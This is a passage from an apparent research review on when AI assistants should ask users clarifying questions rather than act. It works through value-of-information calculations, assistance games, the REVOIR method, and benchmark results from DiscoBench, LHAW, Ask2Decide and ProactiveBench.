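| Pick an order for the files | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
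| Keep the old drafts | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Delete the old drafts | 0.2 | 20 | 4.00 | 0.60 |

The assistant should pick an order without asking. It should ask about the drafts, though asking is better than keeping them by only 0.04, compared with 1.0 when the principal couldn't correct anything. Deleting the drafts is most likely to be right, but the assistant should not delete them without asking, because deletion can't be undone.

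When a correction fully repairs a mistake, acting is better than asking as long as the chance of a mistake is below 0.6/0.8, or 75%, so acting can be the better choice even when a mistake is more likely than not. This assumes that the principal notices the mistake. If they overlook unwanted drafts a quarter of the time, keeping the drafts has an expected loss of 0.8 × (0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 2) = 0.88, compared with 0.6 for asking, which is clearly better. The choice of order is less sensitive to this, because its expected loss can't exceed 0.5 even if the principal never corrects it.

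A correction may also give too little information. With only two possible orders, "not that one" identifies the other. But if there are eight equally likely ways to arrange the files and the principal only says "no", the assistant will need 3.5 corrections on average. At 0.8 per correction, the expected cost is 2.8. If the first correction names the right arrangement, the expected cost is 7/8 × 0.8 = 0.7.

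The assistant can sometimes make a risky action correctable, for example by moving the drafts to a recycle bin instead of deleting them. It is wrong with probability 0.2, and the principal can then restore them at a loss of 0.8, so the expected loss is 0.16. This is much better than asking, provided the principal notices before the bin is emptied. If they need the drafts, the chance that they notice too late must be below about 11% for the bin to remain the better choice.

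### A reward that only the person knows

These calculations assume that the assistant counts the principal's costs and benefits as its own. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes this assumption in a model now usually called an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state s, the person's action a_H, the robot's action a_R and a parameter θ that describes what the person wants. The person knows θ from the start, while the robot has only a prior over its possible values but can observe the person's actions.

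Because the person and the robot share a reward, the person benefits from teaching and the robot from learning, without a separate reward for either. A person who wants to teach may act differently from one who works alone. In an example from the paper, the person first makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.53, and the robot initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely.

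If the person ignores the robot, their best choice is to make two paperclips, worth 1.06. A robot that expects people to act as if they were alone then concludes that θ is between 0.5 and 1, and makes 90 paperclips, worth 47.7. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.06 at first and gains 2.3 from the robot's work. A clear correction works the same way, since the principal spends a little effort now to get better work later.

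Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that finding the best joint behaviour amounts to solving a POMDP. The robot can act optimally by knowing the current situation and its belief about θ, without remembering the whole history. But each choice in this POMDP must specify what the person would do under every possible θ. With five possible actions and four goals, there are 625 combinations, and with 20 goals there are about 95 trillion. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes this exponential growth by using the fact that the person already knows θ, and also drops the requirement that the person act perfectly rationally.

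The original game keeps the user's preferences, θ, fixed, so it leaves out preferences the user forms while answering questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues add that existing solution methods can't handle goals and messages in ordinary language. Their version of the game includes requests, questions, answers and corrections, and separates tasks that end when the assistant acts from those that end when the user is satisfied.

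### Why one confidence threshold is not enough

A simpler rule is to ask whenever the assistant's confidence is below a threshold. *CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on assistants that remember users' preferences, gives conditions under which this rule is correct: every wrong decision has a loss of 1, every question has a loss of κ, and an answer is wrong with probability ε whichever answer is true. If the assistant always follows the answer, asking has an expected loss of κ + ε, so it should ask when its chance of being wrong without asking is higher than that. With κ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, it should ask when it is less than 85% confident.

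The folder example doesn't meet the first condition, because some mistakes are worse than others. If corrections are impossible and answers are truthful, asking about the order is never worth the loss of 0.6, even at 50% confidence. Asking about the drafts is worth it whenever the probability that the principal wants them deleted is between 0.30 and 0.97. An assistant that asks whenever it is less than 90% confident would ask about the order unnecessarily. If it were 95% confident that the principal wanted the drafts deleted, it would delete them without asking, for an expected loss of 1.0 instead of 0.6.

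Dong and colleagues used GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash to compare the value-of-information rule with thresholds and with fixed numbers of questions in four domains. Two were the animal game and the medical diagnosis task described earlier. In the third, an assistant saw which flights a user had chosen in five earlier rounds and predicted which of three new flights the user would choose. The fourth was a simulated online shop, where the researchers had removed details such as size and colour from the user's request.

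Two conversations show how stakes affect the value rule. With a penalty of 0.05 per question, the rule ended the animal game after eight questions, at 55% confidence in the correct answer. A 90% confidence threshold would have required 17 questions. In the diagnosis conversation, confidence in irritable bowel syndrome reached 90% after nine questions, but that diagnosis was wrong. The estimated value of another question was still 0.70, because a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess. The questions therefore continued, and after 13 the diagnosis had changed to constipation.

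Across all domains, Dong and colleagues report that their rule matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The largest gain, 1.36 points, was for Gemini-2.5-Flash on the animal and medical games combined:

| Cost per question | Best tuned alternative | Its score | Value-of-information rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Ask until 90% confident | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Ask until 90% confident | 6.88 | 7.72 |
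| 0.05 | Always ask five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Ask until 50% confident | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | Ask nothing | 0 | −0.96 |

The best alternative changes with the cost of asking, which is a good reason not to fix a threshold in advance. But the value rule was outperformed at the two highest costs, where restraint matters most, and at a cost of 0.20 it did worse than asking nothing. An accurate version would on average do at least as well as asking nothing, so the model probably overestimated the value of the answers. This can happen when a language model supplies the probabilities. Dong and colleagues found that the model's confidence was less reliable for diagnoses than for animals.

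The gain of 1.36 is also smaller than it may seem. The combined scores in the paper's detailed results correspond to ten animal games plus one diagnosis, with a maximum of 20. For the same model and cost, those results also show a lead of only 0.26, with 4.05 for the value rule and 3.79 for a model that decides for itself when to stop. In the shop, at a cost of 0.05, GPT-4.1 scored slightly lower with the value rule (0.52) than without any questions (0.54). The experiments are stronger evidence for adapting to stakes and costs than for these particular estimates.

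### How REVOIR compares asking with acting

Dong and colleagues treat the assistant's action as final. REVOIR (Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning), the method of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, also considers that the user may correct it. When answering an ambiguous question, it works as follows:

1. A language model proposes five intents the user might have. On later turns it can keep, drop or replace them.
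2. The model rates from 0 to 10 how well each intent fits the conversation, and the program rescales the ratings into weights that add up to 1.
3. The model drafts an answer and rates how well the draft would serve each intent, from 0 to 1. The weighted average, minus the cost of reading the draft, is the value of acting if the draft is final.
4. The model proposes five clarifying questions. For each question, it simulates the reply of a user with each intent, updates the weights, and drafts and rates a new answer. The average rating, minus the costs of the question and reply, gives the value of asking.
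5. If the user can correct the draft, the model simulates corrections in the same way, and the program adds their expected benefit to the value of acting. It also allows for corrections after a clarifying question.
6. The program asks the best question if that has a higher value than acting. Otherwise it sends the draft.

The value of acting in step 5 is approximately

V_act = R + (1 − w_max) × Σ w_n × (R_n − C_n)

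R is the value of the current draft, and w_n is the weight of intent n. R_n is the value of the new draft after a user with intent n corrects the current one, and C_n is the penalty for that correction. The program roughly estimates the chance that the user will object as 1 − w_max, where w_max is the largest weight.

Suppose the most likely intent has a probability of 0.6, and an answer scores 0.9 if it fits the user's intent and 0 otherwise. If the user replies to a clarifying question or corrects a wrong answer, the assistant learns the intent, but the score drops by 0.1. When the first answer is final, acting has an expected score of 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 and asking has a score of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.80, so the assistant asks. When the user can correct the answer, the expected score for acting rises to 0.54 + 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.86, so the assistant answers at once.

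If the actual intent isn't among the five, the program may rate a wrong one as very likely and underestimate the chance of a correction. The method also looks only one question ahead, so it could miss two questions that are useful only together, like those about the report's two readers. A reply helps only if the model then writes a better answer. In this test it drafted just one answer each time, so a poor draft could cancel the benefit of a useful reply.

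### Cooking for someone with unstated preferences

The first experiment used ADAPT, a text simulation in which an assistant prepares breakfast for someone with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food. The score was the share of preferences that the finished meal satisfied. A language model played the person, and REVOIR had to ask all its questions before it started cooking. Personas counted as familiar if they were among the examples given to REVOIR or used to train the fine-tuned methods, and as new otherwise.

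| Method | Satisfied, familiar personas | Satisfied, new personas | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| Prompted to reason before each action (ReAct) | 36.1% | 36.8% | 2.3–2.4 |
| Fine-tuned to ask (Reflection-DPO) | 44.1% | 42.9% | 9.5–9.8 |
| Always asks | 52.1% | 50.8% | 22 |
| REVOIR without examples | 51.5% | 49.5% | 2.0–2.2 |
| REVOIR with examples | 58.8% | 56.0% | 2.0–2.1 |
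| Knows all the preferences | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

When given examples, REVOIR satisfied 13 to 15 percentage points more preferences than the fine-tuned method and asked about a fifth as many questions. For familiar personas, the examples included the preferences of the person being served, so 56.0% is the better estimate for someone new.

The ask-or-act rule explains only part of this improvement. Most of it came from keeping a separate probability for each preference, which let the version in the table ask about one preference without having to guess the whole set correctly. Without examples, a version of REVOIR that weighed complete sets of preferences satisfied only 33–36% of preferences, no better than ReAct with a similar number of questions.

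The test also provides little evidence about the burden of questions. The penalty for each question was just 0.0005, so asking was worthwhile if it was expected to raise satisfaction by more than 0.05 percentage points. REVOIR still stopped after about two questions. A model that knew every preference reached 65.5% satisfaction, so further questions may well have been worth the penalty, and the program's rough estimates may have missed those small gains.

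### Answers that the user can correct

The second experiment used CondAmbigQA, a collection of ambiguous questions such as "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?", whose answer depends on which version of the film the user means. In one condition, the first answer was final. In the other, a simulated user could reject it and clarify the question. A language model scored the final answers from 0 to 1.

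REVOIR penalized messages that exceeded a word budget. The penalty rose linearly from 0 at the budget to 1 at twice the budget. For example, if the user's budget was 50 words, a 75-word reply incurred a penalty of 0.5. The assistant could ask any number of short questions without penalty, so the penalty didn't reflect the burden of each interruption.

The researchers compared REVOIR with a version that was identical except that it chose questions by information gain. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model.

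| Method | Questions, first answer final | Score | Questions and corrections, user can correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.541 | 5.1 | 0.568 |
| Asks until entropy is low enough | 3.9 | 0.522 | 11.9 | 0.541 |
| Information gain, smallest budget | 2.0 | 0.526 | 3.6 | 0.560 |
| Information gain, largest budget | 9.1 | 0.536 | 10.2 | 0.556 |
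| REVOIR, smallest budget | 1.9 | 0.537 | 2.2 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR, largest budget | 5.6 | 0.553 | 3.9 | 0.562 |

REVOIR mainly saved the user effort. With corrections and at its best budget, information gain scored slightly higher than REVOIR at its best (0.577 compared with 0.569), but it needed 6.9 questions and corrections instead of 3.6. The score differences are small, but so is the available range, since a model that had seen the correct answer and reworded it scored only 0.619.

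Allowing corrections reduced REVOIR's total number of questions and corrections at every budget except the smallest, where the total rose from 1.9 to 2.2. For the other methods in the table that ask questions, the total always rose, because they kept asking nearly as many questions or more and then received corrections as well. REVOIR needs more computation, though. When the first answer was final, it processed roughly four to eight times as much text as ReAct.

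Sometimes an assistant can avoid both the question and the correction by covering several interpretations. When asked about Santa, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed the actors from four versions of the film. When it used more than minimal reasoning, its direct answers scored higher than all the methods that asked questions. The scoring didn't penalise length, which partly explains this result. Still, a short list is often easier to read than a question followed by an answer. Covering several interpretations works less well for actions, because an assistant can't, for example, both keep and delete the same drafts.

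All of these tests used a simulated user. REVOIR still performed well when that user gave unhelpful replies such as "Just go with your best guess" 20% of the time, although the program hadn't accounted for such replies. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had nine people judge whether logged answers would have satisfied them. These people agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases, but in only 8 of the 18 cases where the simulated user was dissatisfied. Real users may therefore correct the assistant less often than the simulation suggests, either because they find the answer good enough or because they miss a mistake.

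### When the answer arrives too late

If the assistant acts first, any correction comes after the work is done. On a long task, the principal may then have to wait while the assistant starts again. Suppose two goals are equally likely, a question carries a penalty of 0.6, and a correction carries a penalty of 0.8 plus 0.1 for every step the assistant has to redo. If it has to redo n steps, acting first has an expected penalty of 0.5 × (0.8 + 0.1n), which exceeds 0.6 when n is greater than four. The assistant could work on a few files first and show the principal the result, so that it has less to redo if the goal is wrong.

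Gulati and colleagues, whose experiment on delayed answers came up earlier, argue that an agent becomes committed as its actions come to depend on a guess. This limits the benefit of learning the truth at time t:

VoI(t) ≤ VoI(0) × (1 − C(t))

C(t) is the degree of commitment, from 0 to 1. Suppose an answer is worth 1.6 at the start and asking for it carries a penalty of 0.6. Asking is no longer worthwhile once C(t) exceeds 0.625. The researchers expected commitment to rise quickly when the goal is missing, because nearly every action depends on the goal. They expected a slower rise when an input such as a data source is missing, because it affects only some steps and the agent may find it for itself.

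To test this, they used 84 tasks with missing information, drawn from three tests of AI agents. For each task and model, they first counted the agent's actions when it had complete instructions. In later runs, they inserted the missing text as a user message after about 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of that number of actions. The agent couldn't ask for the information. The table compares success rates on MCP-Atlas with those on SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of repairs to real code.

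| Missing information and test | Never missing | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |
| Constraint, MCP-Atlas | 12% | 17% | 13% | 13% | 13% | 13% | 12% |
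| Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro | 81% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 56% |

On SWE-Bench Pro, supplying a missing goal after 90% of the expected actions still raised the success rate from 46% to 71%. The steep early drop for missing goals on MCP-Atlas did not recur there. Rewriting code may be easier than recovering from the wrong sequence of tool calls. According to the paper's abstract, any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none, but the SWE-Bench Pro results contradict this for goals, inputs and constraints.

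The effect of a missing constraint, such as a rule or limit, could be measured only on SWE-Bench Pro, where the benefit of supplying it shrank gradually with delay. On MCP-Atlas, agents rarely succeeded even when they had the constraint from the start. Missing background knowledge, the fourth kind, had too few cases for a firm conclusion. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents did worse when they had that knowledge from the start than when they never got it, which Gulati and colleagues attribute to chance. The third test, simulated office work, was too hard for timing to clearly affect success. Even there, the share of earlier actions absent from runs with complete instructions rose from zero at the 10% point to 22% at the 90% point, though some of those actions may have helped the agent explore.

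These results favour settling the goal before starting work, especially when mistakes are hard to undo. An assistant can wait longer to ask about an input that it has a good chance of finding on its own. However, the experiment left out the downsides of asking, and the agents received the missing information whether or not they had noticed they needed it.

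## How well do current AI systems choose their questions?

To get missing information from a user, an agent must notice the gap, choose a question that would fill it, and use the answer. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) examined these three steps in software repairs with incomplete instructions. The agents performed up to 74% better when they consulted the user than when they worked alone.

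A single success rate doesn't show which step went wrong. Suppose an agent notices half of the gaps, asks a suitable question about 90% of those, and uses 90% of the answers correctly. It then fills 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 41%, of the gaps. Perfect questions would raise this only to 45%, while noticing every gap would raise it to 81%.

### Noticing that something is missing

*When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiscoBench, a test of 211 multi-step search tasks, mostly in Chinese, that contain 463 deliberate ambiguities. One task starts from a game that "won an award", but the studio that made it has two award-winning games. An agent that picks the wrong one can still find a publisher for the next step, so it gets no sign that all its later searches concern the wrong game. If it asks, a simulated user (another language model) tells it which award the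 game won.

The agents got no hint that a task might be ambiguous. The best of 11 models, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, answered 43.1% of the tasks correctly, compared with 71.4% when the researchers removed the ambiguities. It asked a well-aimed question at only 47% of the ambiguous points it reached. Qwen3.6-Max asked a total of about 15 questions across the 211 tasks and answered 12.3% of the tasks correctly.

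Telling the agents to watch for ambiguity helped them notice it more than it helped them finish the task. Across ten models, the average F1 score for detection, which combines the share of ambiguities found with the share of questions that were needed, rose from 45.3% to 64.9%. Average accuracy rose only from 28.6% to 33.7%. For Claude Opus 4.7, detection improved by 20 points, while accuracy fell by about one point.

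Agents often kept searching when they could have asked. Tao and colleagues compared what nine models did at 146 ambiguous points that all of them had reached:

| What the agent did | Share of points it got past |
|---|---|
| Searched, then asked | 93.4% |
| Guessed after at most three searches | 56.5% |
| Guessed after more than three searches | 51.9% |

The researchers suggest that agents that search repeatedly have often found several candidates but fail to ask the user to choose between them. The comparison doesn't prove that the extra searching did harm, because agents may search longest at the hardest points. The advantage of asking is much larger, though this is partly because the user always has a decisive clue.

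It is unclear whether more reasoning helps an agent notice ambiguities. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro noticed 37% of ambiguities at medium reasoning effort and 47% at high effort. But in tests by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, agents asked for fewer clarifications as reasoning effort increased. One possible explanation is that a search turns up rival candidates for the agent to compare, while an agent with only a vague request can reason its way to a single interpretation.

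How often an agent asks also depends on the kind of work. In *LHAW*, a study from Scale AI, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) created 285 incomplete tasks by removing one or two pieces of information from complete instructions. They ran agents on each task to see whether the missing information mattered. In 121 tasks, the agents always failed without it. In 94, the results varied, and in the other 70, the agents reliably succeeded without it. The table shows two of the three sources of tasks, MCP-Atlas (using software tools) and SWE-Bench Pro (repairing real code). A task counts as a success if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

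| Model | MCP-Atlas: runs with a question | Success without and with a user to ask | SWE-Bench Pro: runs with a question | Success without and with a user to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42%, 74% | 81% | 69%, 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39%, 71% | 11% | 79%, 79% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44%, 65% | 0% | 73%, 72% |

A coding agent can find much of what it needs in the code, so a low rate of asking isn't always a problem. But GPT-5.2 gained 22 points on the same repairs by asking, which suggests that the other two models missed useful information. Gemini 3 Flash never asked questions on these repairs, so its one-point change is noise. These models date from late 2025, and newer ones may ask at different rates.

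Some models that seem to notice missing information are only avoiding the answer "I don't know". In *ProactiveBench*, De Min, Roy and colleagues (2026) tested 22 multimodal models, which process images as well as text, on pictures that don't show enough to answer the question. For instance, the object may be hidden behind blocks, which the model can ask the user to move. At each step, the model chooses between such requests, four possible answers and "I don't know". On average, the models identified the object 79.8% of the time when given a clear picture, but only about 17.5% of the time when they had to ask for one. Guessing rarely worked because the researchers had removed most of the pictures that models could identify at first sight.

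To check whether the requests reflected understanding, De Min and colleagues replaced the sensible ones with absurd ones, such as rewinding the video when the picture was a sketch. One version of LLaVA-NeXT then chose requests more often, with the rate rising from 37% to 49%. Hints also increased requests across the models. They raised average accuracy to 25.8%, no better than random choice, and in 16% of cases the model kept making requests until it ran out of steps.

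### Choosing the question that matters

A model that asks willingly may still ask about the wrong things. Measuring this requires knowing which missing facts would change the decision. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduced Ask2Decide, a test that uses an optimisation program to identify those facts. It has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles, scheduling crews and assigning nurses. The agent gets a short request and a set of records. An operator, played by a person or a program, knows facts that are missing or wrong in the records.

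In one task, the agent plans rides for two vehicles. According to the records, vehicle 1 must be back by 11:40, but the operator knows that today it must be back by 10:00, which changes the best plan. The operator also knows that vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40, which sounds just as important but does not change the best plan. The researchers call such a fact a twin.

They define the importance of a fact h by its regret:

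regret(h) = min over plans x of max{loss of x without h, loss of x with h}

A plan that can't be carried out has a loss of 1. Otherwise, the loss is the fraction by which the plan is worse than the best one, capped at 1. Suppose a short route takes 100 minutes and a detour takes 120, and the agent doesn't know whether the bridge on the short route is closed. The loss could be 1 for the short route but is at most 0.2 for the detour, so the regret is the lower of the two, 0.2. A regret of zero means that one plan is best whether or not the bridge is closed, so the answer can't improve the decision. Unlike the value of information, regret is based on the worst case rather than the average, so it can be calculated without probabilities.

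A fact can have a large effect on the result and still have zero regret. In a task about blending sweets, the true price of glucose syrup cuts the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend stays the same, so asking about the price could not have saved the $450. Regret also depends on what else the agent knows. In the vehicle task, a 25-minute limit on rides has a regret of zero on its own and 0.141 once the other facts are known. An agent that judges each question separately could miss this limit, as with the two facts about the report's readers.

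The operator can send up to 15 messages and answers only questions about specific objects, so a general question such as "Are there any other constraints?" reveals nothing. The agent is told that its first plan counts. It then submits a plan, which it can revise twice if the operator rejects it. In the main experiment, a simulated operator answered questions from four recent models.

| Model | Questions per task | Relevant facts learned | Twins learned | First plans that can't be carried out | Average loss, first plan | Average loss when told everything |
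|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 52% | 41% | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 39% | 32% | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 43% | 38% | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 3% | 0% | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 |

The three models that regularly asked questions learned 39–52% of the relevant facts and 32–41% of the twins. An agent that asked without considering the plan would learn both at about the same rate, so these models were only slightly selective. The difference is uncertain because each model attempted each task only once. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the 95% intervals are 42–63% for relevant facts and 30–53% for twins. The operator sometimes volunteered facts, but counting only those that a question was aimed at changes the difference little. By that count, GPT-6.1 Sol learned 39% of the relevant facts and 27% of the twins.

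On 17 larger tasks, the preference for relevant facts over their twins disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task but learned 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the twins. When there are many flights, vessels or clients to ask about, a few more questions don't help much unless the agent can work out which answers might change its plan.

Tang and colleagues ban general questions because the answer to one could reveal every hidden fact at once. This makes the test harder than much real work, where a new dispatcher would probably start by asking a colleague what had changed since yesterday. The results therefore show how well agents guess which particular record is wrong, not how well they would do if they could begin with an open question. Each agent also had a program for solving planning problems, and could have changed one number at a time to see which changes would alter the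 plan. Tang and colleagues suggest ranking questions this way but haven't tested it.

Agents choose more carefully when they believe questions are a burden. In a further LHAW experiment, Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was sitting with it, waiting to help, or that the user was very busy and it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. In 300 runs on MCP-Atlas, it asked the waiting user 266 questions and the busy one 124. The questions improved its average score on intermediate steps by 25.6 points with the waiting user and 16.7 points with the busy one. It got about two-thirds of the benefit with less than half as many questions, so the questions it dropped were on average less useful than those it still asked.

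The same study used a language model to judge what was wrong with the agents' questions. The most common fault was packing several questions into one message. The judge found unnecessary questions in 38% of GPT-5.2's runs that included a question, compared with 8% for Gemini 3 Flash. It found that Gemini 3 Flash asked too little in 31% of its runs and GPT-5.2 in 21%. On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points from access to the user, but Sonnet asked roughly half as many questions.

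### Using the answer

Strong search agents usually make good use of a clear answer. When Gemini 3.1 Pro asked a question at a checkpoint in DiscoBench, the question was well aimed 87.8% of the time. In 82.2% of cases, the question was well aimed and the agent got past the checkpoint, so about 94% of its well-aimed questions led to progress. For MiniMax-M2.7, only about 77% did. Qwen3.6-Max did as well as Gemini when it asked, but it hardly ever asked, so its figures rest on very few questions. These rates come from a favourable setting, since Tao and colleagues wrote each clue to resolve the ambiguity.

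Longer tasks give models more chances to fail after they get an answer. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 47% of the incomplete MCP-Atlas tasks without a user to ask and 78% with one, but it had succeeded on all of them when the instructions were complete. Some of the remaining gap comes from questions it never asked. In the LHAW runs with questions, the judge also found that models failed to use what they had learned in 7–15% of cases and misinterpreted the reply in 8–30%. GPT-5.2 did worst on both measures.

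An agent can also plan badly even when it has all the facts. GPT-6.1 Sol's average loss in Ask2Decide was only 0.03 when it received all the facts at the start, so most of its loss when it had to ask came from not finding them out. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's loss with all the facts was 0.59 on the 17 larger tasks, so better questions alone would not have been enough. In the Battleship study, too, better questions hardly helped a small model that aimed its shots badly.

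The final result is a poor measure of how well an agent asked questions, because agents can also learn when the operator rejects a plan. After up to two revisions, the average loss of the three models that asked regularly fell to between 0.42 and 0.45, although the losses of their first plans had differed much more. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost nothing, and its loss still fell from 0.98 to 0.62. How much an agent can recover depends on what the operator says when rejecting a plan.

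### What real people leave out

To find out how people respond, Tang and colleagues had 19 participants play the operator in 79 sessions covering 22 of the tasks, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the agent. The participants weren't experts in routing or staffing, so the researchers gave them the hidden facts as notes, along with a check of whether each plan would work. The researchers compared the 321 replies, which participants gave in their own words, with those of an ordinary simulated operator, a language model with the same notes and a prompt telling it how to answer.

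After a wrong plan, 43% of the people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of the simulated operator's replies. A person might write "That won't work" without adding that vehicle 1 has to be back by 10:00.

This difference can make a poor questioner look competent. Suppose an agent never asks questions and can correct its plan only if someone states a fact it is missing. If each rejection omits that fact with probability 0.07, an agent with two chances to revise would end with a correct plan 99.5% of the time. If the probability is 0.43, that falls to 82%. A benchmark that scores only the final result would then credit the agent for a fact the simulated user volunteered.

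The actual effect on the final plans was much smaller. With people, 7.6% of the final plans couldn't be carried out, compared with 6.1% with the ordinary simulated operator. For the first plans, the rate was lower with people (32.9%) than with the simulated operator (48.5%). This may be partly because people stated slightly more facts per reply overall (1.36 compared with 1.24). A simulated user can therefore make an agent look better or worse, depending on when the test measures success.

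The researchers then built a second, calibrated simulated operator, which copies how often people reject a plan without explanation, how much they write and how many facts they give. This calibrated operator answered the four models in the main experiment. It left out the correcting fact in 48% of replies after a wrong plan, much closer to the rate for people than the ordinary operator was. Averaged over 11 measures, its replies were about half as far from people's as the ordinary operator's were. It is less clear whether it also leads to more realistic results, because the average final loss was 0.117 with people, 0.100 with the calibrated operator and 0.085 with the ordinary one, with overlapping uncertainty intervals.

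The 43% figure comes from a small group of people who worked from prepared notes and were told to answer only specific questions, so it may not hold for someone discussing their own work. The direction of the result is more reliable than the exact rate. Tang and colleagues also cite previous comparisons in which simulated users gave more complete information than real people did, and gave it earlier in the conversation.

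Success rates after asking are probably too high for ordinary use, because simulated users can answer more easily than real people. The simulated user in DiscoBench has a prepared clue for every ambiguity, and the one in LHAW has the exact text that the researchers removed. A real user may have to search their memory or interrupt other work to answer. The finding that agents often fail to ask at all is less affected by this problem, because an agent decides whether to ask its first question before the user has replied.

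### Missing goals and missing facts

Most of this evidence concerns facts about the world rather than what the user wants. In ProactiveBench, the goal is clear but the image is inadequate. In Ask2Decide, only 9% of the hidden facts change what the plan should optimise, while 48% change a number in the planning problem, 25% add a constraint and 18% make something unavailable.

DiscoBench is closer to goal recognition, because the agent asks questions to find out what the user meant, such as which award they had in mind. Some ambiguities concern the user's standard, such as whether a city's beer festival ranks among the top three in China or in the world. But 27% of the ambiguities are factual mistakes in the question, and every question has one correct answer. Tao and colleagues leave personal preferences to future work.

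LHAW most directly tests how agents handle missing goals, because it labels the tasks in which the agent doesn't know what to produce or what would count as success. The table shows how many percentage points the success rate rose when the agent could ask questions. TheAgentCompany simulates office work.

| Model | Missing goal, MCP-Atlas | Missing input, MCP-Atlas | Missing goal, TheAgentCompany | Missing input, TheAgentCompany |
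|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.8 | 42.9 | 11.8 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.1 | 40.8 | 10.6 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.7 | 30.6 | 9.8 | 2.3 |

Asking about goals helped all three models in both settings. Whether it helped more than asking about inputs, such as which file to use, depended on the setting. In the office tasks, the models gained almost nothing from asking about inputs, perhaps because they could find some inputs by looking around.

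Even here, the missing goal is a phrase that somebody deleted from a complete instruction, so the simulated user can supply it. A principal who says "Clean up the project folder" may not have a complete instruction in mind. The breakfast task used to test REVOIR is closer to this situation, but its preferences were also fixed in advance.

### Training a model to ask

If current models ask too few questions or ask about the wrong things, training might improve them. Deciding what to reward is difficult because a question doesn't complete the task. According to Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, existing training methods reward the quality of the assistant's later responses. STaR-GATE (2024) was an early example, and CollabLLM (2025) takes the same general approach. So do Zhang, Knox and Choi (2025), who score a question by simulating the turns that follow it.

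Suppose a request has two equally likely readings, and a response scores 1 if it fits the user's reading and 0 if it doesn't. A direct answer scores 0.5 on average. To score a question, the trainer simulates a user with each reading, lets the assistant respond to the user's reply, and averages the results. If the average is 0.9, training makes the assistant more likely to ask in similar situations. If the request is clear and a direct answer scores 0.95, training also favors a question that raises the score to 0.96, unless the trainer subtracts something for the user's time.

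Nguyen-Hien and colleagues object that these methods typically assume every question places the same burden on the user, and that STaR-GATE and the method of Zhang, Knox and Choi also assume the conversation ends once the assistant commits to an answer. A model trained in this way is not rewarded for asking a busy person less often, or for letting the user correct a mistake that is easy to fix.

De Min and colleagues tried a simpler reward. During training, the model generated eight responses to each picture. A correct answer earned 1, a valid request for help earned a fixed amount r, and anything else earned 0. A model that maximises this reward should answer when its chance of being right is above r and ask when it is below. With r = 0.5, for example, it should ask when its chance of being right is below 50%. With r = 1, answering never earns more than asking, so the model can ask every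 time without losing reward.

Two small models were trained on sketches and cropped photographs, then tested on these and on five kinds of material not used in training. One was a set of videos where the first frame usually doesn't show the important object or action, and the model can request an earlier or later frame. The results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B on these videos show how sensitive the method is to r.

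| Reward for a request | Correct answers | Requests per video |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 12.4% | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 52.8% | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 55.6% | 1.7 |
| 1 | 5.4% | 18.6 |

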